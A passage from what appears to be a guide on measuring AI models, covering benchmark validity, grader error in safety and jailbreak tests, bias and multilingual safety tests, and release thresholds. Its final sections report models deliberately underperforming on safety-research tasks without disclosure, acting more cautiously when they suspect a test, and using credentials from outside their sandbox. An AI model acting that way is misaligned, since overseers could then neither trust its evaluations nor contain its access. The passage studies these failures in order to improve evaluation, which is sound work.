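| Randomised trial | People or tasks assigned by chance to AI or no AI | People who refuse to work without AI, and effects that take longer than the trial |
| A/B test | Users of a live product assigned by chance to one of two versions | Whether either version is better than no AI, and anything the product doesn't record |
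| Usage records | What people did with the AI, or before and after they got it | What they would have done without it |
| User ratings | How helpful people think the AI was | Errors they didn't notice and time they misjudged |

A/B tests are good for choosing between two models because a company with a popular product can compare them on thousands of users at little cost. But it is hard to find a recorded outcome that measures what the company wants to measure. For example, people may end conversations with a medical chatbot sooner because they got a clear answer or because they gave up.

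Usage records are best at showing which tasks people bring. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, so a benchmark that contained only hard calculations would miss most of it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and a benchmark that grades only the first reply leaves out these follow-ups. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, but this matters less for a description of how people use ChatGPT than it would for a claim about how much they benefit from it.

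Estimating that gain from records is much harder. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an LLM judge to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members, how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI points out that estimates of this kind overstate the gain when people take on work they would not have done by hand. For example, suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart tool in two hours instead of 20, which looks like a tenfold speedup and a saving of 18 hours. If the tool was worth only three hours of the engineer's time, the engineer would not have built it by hand, and the real gain is one hour.

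Records are more convincing when some people get the AI earlier than others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes at firms that had adopted the tools with those at firms that hadn't yet, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A coding benchmark can't detect such review delays, and a trial that times single tasks could easily miss them too.

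Users' ratings are the cheapest evidence to collect and the least reliable for measuring how large an effect is. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimate was off by 39 percentage points. When METR surveyed technical workers in 2026, they reported a median speedup of three times, but an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Ratings are still useful for finding out what annoys people or whether they will keep using a product.

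### Do higher-scoring models get better results?

A single trial can show that one model's score was too optimistic. Testing whether models with higher scores also help people more requires an outcome for each of several models. Researchers usually summarize the results with the correlation r between the models' benchmark scores and their outcomes.

With few models, that correlation is very uncertain. The standard way to find its 95% interval is to convert it to

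z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert the two ends back. Suppose r is 0.8 for ten models. Then z is 1.10 and the margin is 0.74, so z lies between 0.36 and 1.84. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. At the lower end, the benchmark would account for only 12% of the variation in outcomes, and at the upper end for 90%. With 50 models, the interval would be 0.67 to 0.88.

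Even this assumes that the models are independent. Five versions of one model at different reasoning settings provide less evidence than five models from different developers. The Oxford-led trial compared only three models, so it could show that benchmark scores failed to predict which scenarios would go badly, but not whether they predict which models are best for patients.

Noise in the outcomes also makes real relationships look weaker. If half of the variation in measured outcomes is luck, because each model had only a few users, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57. And if every model gets the same result, as when all six of Hong's models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, there is no correlation to calculate. Two of the six rank at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index. Because all six failed, the pass-or-fail result can't show whether the index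 ranks models correctly for such work, though a graded measure might.

A high correlation also doesn't make the scores accurate predictions. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a benchmark and resolve 10%, 12% and 14% of a firm's bugs, the correlation is perfect even though the scores are far too high. The firm should also report how far the predictions were from the results, in units such as percentage points or minutes.

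### Does the benchmark add anything to a general score?

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If researchers compare models released between 2023 and 2026, chemistry scores will correlate with skill in translating poetry, even if knowing chemistry doesn't help a model translate. A benchmark can therefore predict an outcome well simply because it tracks general ability or release date.

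One way to check is to calculate the correlation that remains after accounting for a general capability score. If b is the benchmark, o the outcome and g the general score, this partial correlation is

(r_bo − r_bg × r_og) / √[(1 − r_bg²)(1 − r_og²)].

Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the outcome and 0.9 with the general score, and the general score correlates at 0.85 with the outcome. The partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.765) / 0.23, or about 0.15, so the benchmark adds almost nothing to the public general score as a predictor. With ten models, though, the interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.57 to 0.74, so the data could not rule out a large contribution.

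Two 2026 studies tested this on benchmarks of professional work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* generated a separate benchmark for each occupation and compared models' scores with their GDPval scores for the same occupation. The average rank correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. This is encouraging for anyone building a benchmark for a particular job, but the comparison covered only about ten models, so each correlation is very uncertain.

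Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger sample of 96 model configurations from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. All had scores on the same 12 benchmarks, four of which involve professional work or multi-step tool use, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

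Zhu then left out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted it from other information:

| Used for the prediction | Variation explained in the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size only | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors calculated from the other 11 | 81% |

Knowing little more than a model's release date therefore gets a forecaster more than halfway to the best prediction. The gain from 77% to 81% is small but statistically significant with linear methods, which predicted best. With decision-tree methods, the single average did better. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by at least as much, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of the differences between models, but that there is still reason to report benchmarks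 separately on leaderboards.

Both studies predict one set of test scores from another. GDPval at least involves expert judgement, but neither study measured whether people got more done. To test whether a benchmark predicts that, researchers would need outcomes from real use for many models. They could fit one formula that predicts the outcome from the general score alone and a second that also uses the benchmark, then compare the two formulas' errors on models left out of the fitting. It would be best to leave out whole model families at a time, since closely related models are likely to have similar outcomes, which would make the left-out models too easy to predict.

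The user study should also measure results in a different way from the benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 53 models and found that rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Sharing a grading format was a better predictor of how similar two benchmarks' rankings were than being designed to measure the same thing. LLM judges had an especially strong effect. If an LLM judge grades both the benchmark and the user study, some of the correlation may reflect only what that judge tends to score highly.

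Comparing models released within the same few months removes most of the effect of release date and is closer to the choice a buyer faces. It also makes the test harder to pass, because the models are more alike and there are fewer of them.

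## How measurement errors change safety results

The faults that distort capability scores also distort safety scores. But on a safety test, the direction of an error often matters more than its size, because missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

The same fault can push different tests in different directions:

| Fault | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of whether a model refuses harmful requests |
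|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold, prompts or computing budget | Model looks safer | Model looks safer, if real attackers would try harder |
| Grader misses successful attacks or harmful answers | Model looks safer | Model looks safer |
| Grader counts failed attacks or harmless answers | Model looks more dangerous | Model looks more dangerous |
| Crashes and empty replies | Model looks safer | Model looks safer |
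| Test items in the training data | Model looks more dangerous | Model looks safer, if it learned to refuse those exact requests |

A better scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13% to 95%. If a weak scaffold lowered scores on cyberattack tasks by as much, it would hide a serious ability. Contamination makes models look more capable on these tasks than they are, because a model that memorised published solutions to old hacking challenges can score well on them without being able to break into anything new.

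Some benchmarks combine a model's ability and willingness to answer in one score. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a September 2026 analysis of how 100 models answered 16 benchmarks, notes that a model scores equally well on WMDP whether it refuses to answer or doesn't know the answer. But a model that refuses may still know the answer, and could give it to someone who finds a way around the refusal.

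### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of 10,000 requests. An LLM judge flags 90% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 585 in all. The reported rate is about 5.9%, and roughly five in six flagged answers are harmless.

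If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only to 5.4%, because most of it comes from the judge's mistakes, which the improvement doesn't reduce.

The usual correction for grader error recovers the true 1%, but only if the evaluator knows the specificity almost exactly. An estimate of 96% instead of 95% would give a corrected rate of 2.2%, and an estimate of 94% would give a rate slightly below zero. Having people check 500 harmless answers measures the specificity only to within about two points. Having people read all 585 flagged answers is usually better. That still misses the ten harmful answers among the 9,415 that the judge cleared, and a random sample of 500 cleared answers would most likely include none of the ten.

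An automated judge can report too little harm when harm is common and too much when it is rare. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged about ten harmless ones, so the paper treats its attack success rates as lower bounds. About 72% of the answers were harmful, but the judge flagged only 66%. The paper's figures imply that the judge was right about roughly 87% of the harmful answers and 87% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if only 1% of answers were harmful, the judge would flag about 14%.

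### What a clean test rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.030,

so at the usual 95% level, a clean result still allows a failure rate of about 3%. For n trials, the limit is close to 3/n, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

Finding no harmful answers in 100 trials is weaker evidence of safety if prompts are repeated or the judge misses some harmful answers. If the trials are ten runs of each of ten prompts, and the model always reacts to a given prompt in the same way, they count as only ten trials, and the true rate of harmful answers could still be 26%. If the prompts all differ but the judge catches only 60% of harmful answers, the true rate could still be about 5%.

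The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose all the trials are single questions in English. The model always handles these safely, but it fails in 20% of long conversations. If long conversations make up 5% of ordinary use, the overall failure rate is 1%, and a million more single questions would not reveal it. Attackers may see a much higher rate because they look for situations where the model fails.

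### From refusal phrases to rubrics

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase such as "I cannot help".

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading this could be. One paper had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 replies to forbidden requests, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compared several automatic graders with the median rating:

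| Grader | Average score minus human score | Correlation with people's ranking of the jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases greatly overstated the danger and tended to rank weak jailbreaks above strong ones. The moderation tool understated the danger on average. Its scores were off by an average of 0.76 on replies that people had rated above zero.

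StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the reply is. Scoring the quality of the reply matters because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, as the study also found. However, a grader's average error can be near zero even when its individual scores are wrong, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out. On the replies that people rated above zero, StrongREJECT's scores were off by 0.20.

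### Why tests of safety judges disagree

Later work found that judges could still be fooled in both directions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apologetic opening could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Panfilov and colleagues found that models sometimes write deceptive answers that sound harmful enough to fool a judge.

The 2026 paper then ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. On a set that was half harmful and half harmless, four widely used safety judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

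*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better results than *A Coin Flip for Safety*. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 88% of 400 answers, while in *A Coin Flip for Safety* its agreement was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. The best method, JADES, reached 92%. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each.

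The choice of answers probably explains much of the disagreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Its result therefore estimates accuracy on flagged answers, while Mu's 400 answers included refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also defines harm differently from StrongREJECT. It counts malicious code as harmful even if the code wouldn't run, as long as the model was trying to comply, while StrongREJECT looks for information that would help an attacker.

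Mu's second dataset has no refusals, and 73 of its 330 answers are successful jailbreaks. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, was right on 85.5% of these answers, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 78%. Only 65% of the answers it flagged were harmful. JADES wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless answers. Each dataset came from the developers of one of the six methods and could have favoured that method, but JADES also came first on the dataset that its developers didn't create.

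Even a low false alarm rate can ruin a comparison between attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators usually count it as successful if a judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still produce about ten false alarms over 10,000 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. This is crude because when a request has several flagged answers, only one has to be harmful for the attack to have succeeded. Reading more of the flagged answers for each request is more reliable.

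### How test settings reverse comparisons

An evaluator's other choices can also change which model looks safer. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of solved examples and the scoring method. Four of the benchmarks had 48 combinations of settings and the fifth had 12.

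On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed places. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, all six possible orders of the three models appeared. On TruthfulQA, the less common order for one pair appeared in 48% of the combinations, partly because the combinations mixed two scoring methods. When Li and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the answer options, the order on TruthfulQA never changed. When the models wrote out their answers, the less common order appeared in 36% of the combinations.

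These were compressed versions of small models, and each benchmark had only about 295 questions. The measure also counts a reversal even when two models' scores are nearly equal, so some reversals may be noise. The results show that a claim such as "model A is safer than model B" needs to specify the test settings, but they don't show that a large gap between today's leading models would disappear under different settings. Developers' published safety figures are particularly hard to compare because *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) found no broad safety protocol applied consistently across the leading models.

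### BBQ and what a bias test measures

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased one that misreads the passage.

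Suppose a model holds the stereotype but recognizes 90% of these traps, while another has no stereotype but misses 30% of them and guesses a name each time. The biased model would score 90% and the unbiased one 70%. Their wrong answers would distinguish them, because the biased model would always pick the stereotyped person and the unbiased one would pick each person half of the time. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often publish accuracy.

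*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by researchers at Stanford, Michigan and elsewhere, tested this on 53 models. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with their rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The paper calls this shared skill reasoning, though it clearly includes careful reading. Ai2 also found that BBQ scores tracked general reasoning much more than safety.

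BBQ may still measure some bias, but bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. A model's ranking on BBQ's gender questions was closer to its ranking on BBQ's race questions than to its ranking on another benchmark's gender questions. Checking only the final answer can also miss some bias. Ai2's *FairStress*, released in October 2026, found demographic differences in how models defend and explain their decisions, even when the decisions appear fair.

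### Do safety scores mostly track capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. A safety score can therefore rise from one generation of models to the next without any progress specific to safety.

Later studies support this for some benchmarks but not others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests with the same label. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which general capability doesn't explain.

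Ai2 analyzed the scores without labeling the benchmarks by type and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed three dimensions to describe up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Together these explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single safety dimension explained 47%.

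Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused. An overall safety average therefore depends heavily on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes. Researchers who claim that a new training method made a model safer should report the scores separately and compare the model with others of similar general ability.

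### Safety tests in other languages

Translating a safety test can change what it measures. In the Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They ran every prompt ten times and collected 1.9 million answers.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 versions of Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Many of the configurations are the same model with different settings for randomness, so the 22 represent only a few models. Researchers had expected models to fail most often in languages with little training data, and GPT models often did worst in two such languages, Swahili and Javanese.

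Grok's failure to understand some Bengali prompts probably explains little of the result, even though a confused reply counts as safe. Only 2.2% of the Grok replies that Zhang and colleagues checked showed this kind of confusion, and correcting for them barely changed the failure rates. The English result also appeared on a second set of prompts, though partly in different models.

The test set also had faults. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11%. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but a judge might mark the answer unsafe because it isn't a refusal. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 original requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

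Translation errors probably don't explain the overall differences between languages. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a given prompt was in another language, but severe mistranslations were common among the most extreme cases. An evaluator who wants to know which requests a model handles badly in Thai should therefore first check the worst cases with a Thai speaker.

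Bias tests need more than good translation, because stereotypes differ between countries. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, cites a Korean project which found that a machine-translated BBQ measured bias differently from a version adapted to Korean society.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, does no harm to a measurement if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. If it doesn't, the error points the same way on every task. Suppose a model misuses its access in 4% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 0.2% when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs. The measured rate is

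0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 4% = 0.58%,

about a seventh of the rate in real use, if it suspects nothing there. Running 100,000 tasks instead of 1,000 would only put a narrower error bar around 0.58%.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), also describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

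This makes improvements hard to interpret. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Its output also mentioned a possible test more often than that of other recent Claude models, so part of the drop could be because the model behaves more cautiously when it appears to be tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Evaluators can compare runs where the output mentions a possible test with runs where it doesn't, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the scenarios that prompt these mentions may differ in other ways.

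A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) measured something close to this by giving GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks described as either capabilities research or safety research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

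Because the tasks were matched, a difference in ability or task difficulty can't easily explain the result. An evaluator who used only the safety description would have underestimated the model by more than a third. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The comparison also can't show whether the model was doing its best on the capabilities version.

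Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging from the pattern of a model's answers. A weaker model should mostly fail the harder items, so a model that passes hard items and fails easy ones looks suspicious. They told models to behave with maximum caution during an evaluation, either on every item or only on certain ones. When the method was set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught at least 80% of those that changed their behaviour only on certain items. To detect a model that changes its behaviour on every item, the evaluator also needs an earlier measurement of the same model.

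These models were following a simple instruction. A model that deliberately failed only the hardest items would look like an honest, weaker model. If 20 of 1,000 models were sandbagging, the alarm would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deception.

### Setting a release threshold

The developer in the earlier example wants extra safeguards on any model that can truly complete 65% of a set of cyberattack tasks. If the test tends to underestimate ability, the developer has to set the threshold for the measured score below 65%.

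Suppose audits of the grader and trials with better scaffolds suggest that scores are about nine points too low, with a standard error of four points. The test has 200 tasks, which adds a random error of about 3.5 points. The combined standard error is √(4² + 3.5²), or about 5.3 points.

The developer also has to decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. If a miss is R times as bad, safeguards are worth adding when the chance that the model is over the limit exceeds 1 / (R + 1). The threshold is then

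65 − 9 − z × 5.3,

where z is the number of standard errors that leaves this chance in one tail of a normal distribution:

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Add safeguards if the chance of danger exceeds | Threshold for the measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 56% |
| 3 times | 25% | 52% |
| 19 times | 5% | 47% |
| 99 times | 1% | 44% |

This assumes that the developer had no strong view of the model's ability before the test. Before seeing the score, the developer should also write down how much worse one kind of error would be than the other, because that is a judgement about consequences that no benchmark can supply.

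Using ten times as many tasks would raise the 47% threshold only to about 49%, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the bias. Cutting the uncertainty about the bias from four points to one would raise the threshold to 50%. Checking more verdicts or trying better scaffolds may therefore be a better use of money than writing 1,800 new tasks.

A low threshold can cause false alarms. With a threshold of 47%, a model with a true ability of 58% would score about 49% on average and would usually get safeguards it didn't need. If this happens often, the developer will be tempted to ignore the alarms. One solution is to follow any score above the threshold with a more expensive test, using stronger elicitation and expert grading, and to hold the release until that test is finished.

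To support a claim that a model gives harmful answers at most 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 trials with no confirmed failures, or about 4,700 if the rule allows one. People should check the answers that the judge flags, since a judge with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 150 of 3,000 harmless answers. They should also check a sample of the answers it clears.

The test settings need fixing in advance too, or a developer could keep trying until the model passes. Li and colleagues give a formula for how often two setups would disagree about whether a model passes. If a share q of n reasonable setups gives a pass, the share of pairs with different verdicts is

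2n × q(1 − q) / (n − 1).

If a model passes with 36 of 48 setups, two evaluators who chose different setups at random would disagree 38% of the time. For a dangerous behaviour, it is safer to require a pass with every setup an attacker could plausibly use.

None of these margins accounts for deliberate underperformance, because nobody knows how many points a model might be holding back. If a model suspects during most tests that it is being tested, a low score shouldn't be enough to conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. The developer could instead assume that the model has the ability and test whether the safeguards would still prevent harm.
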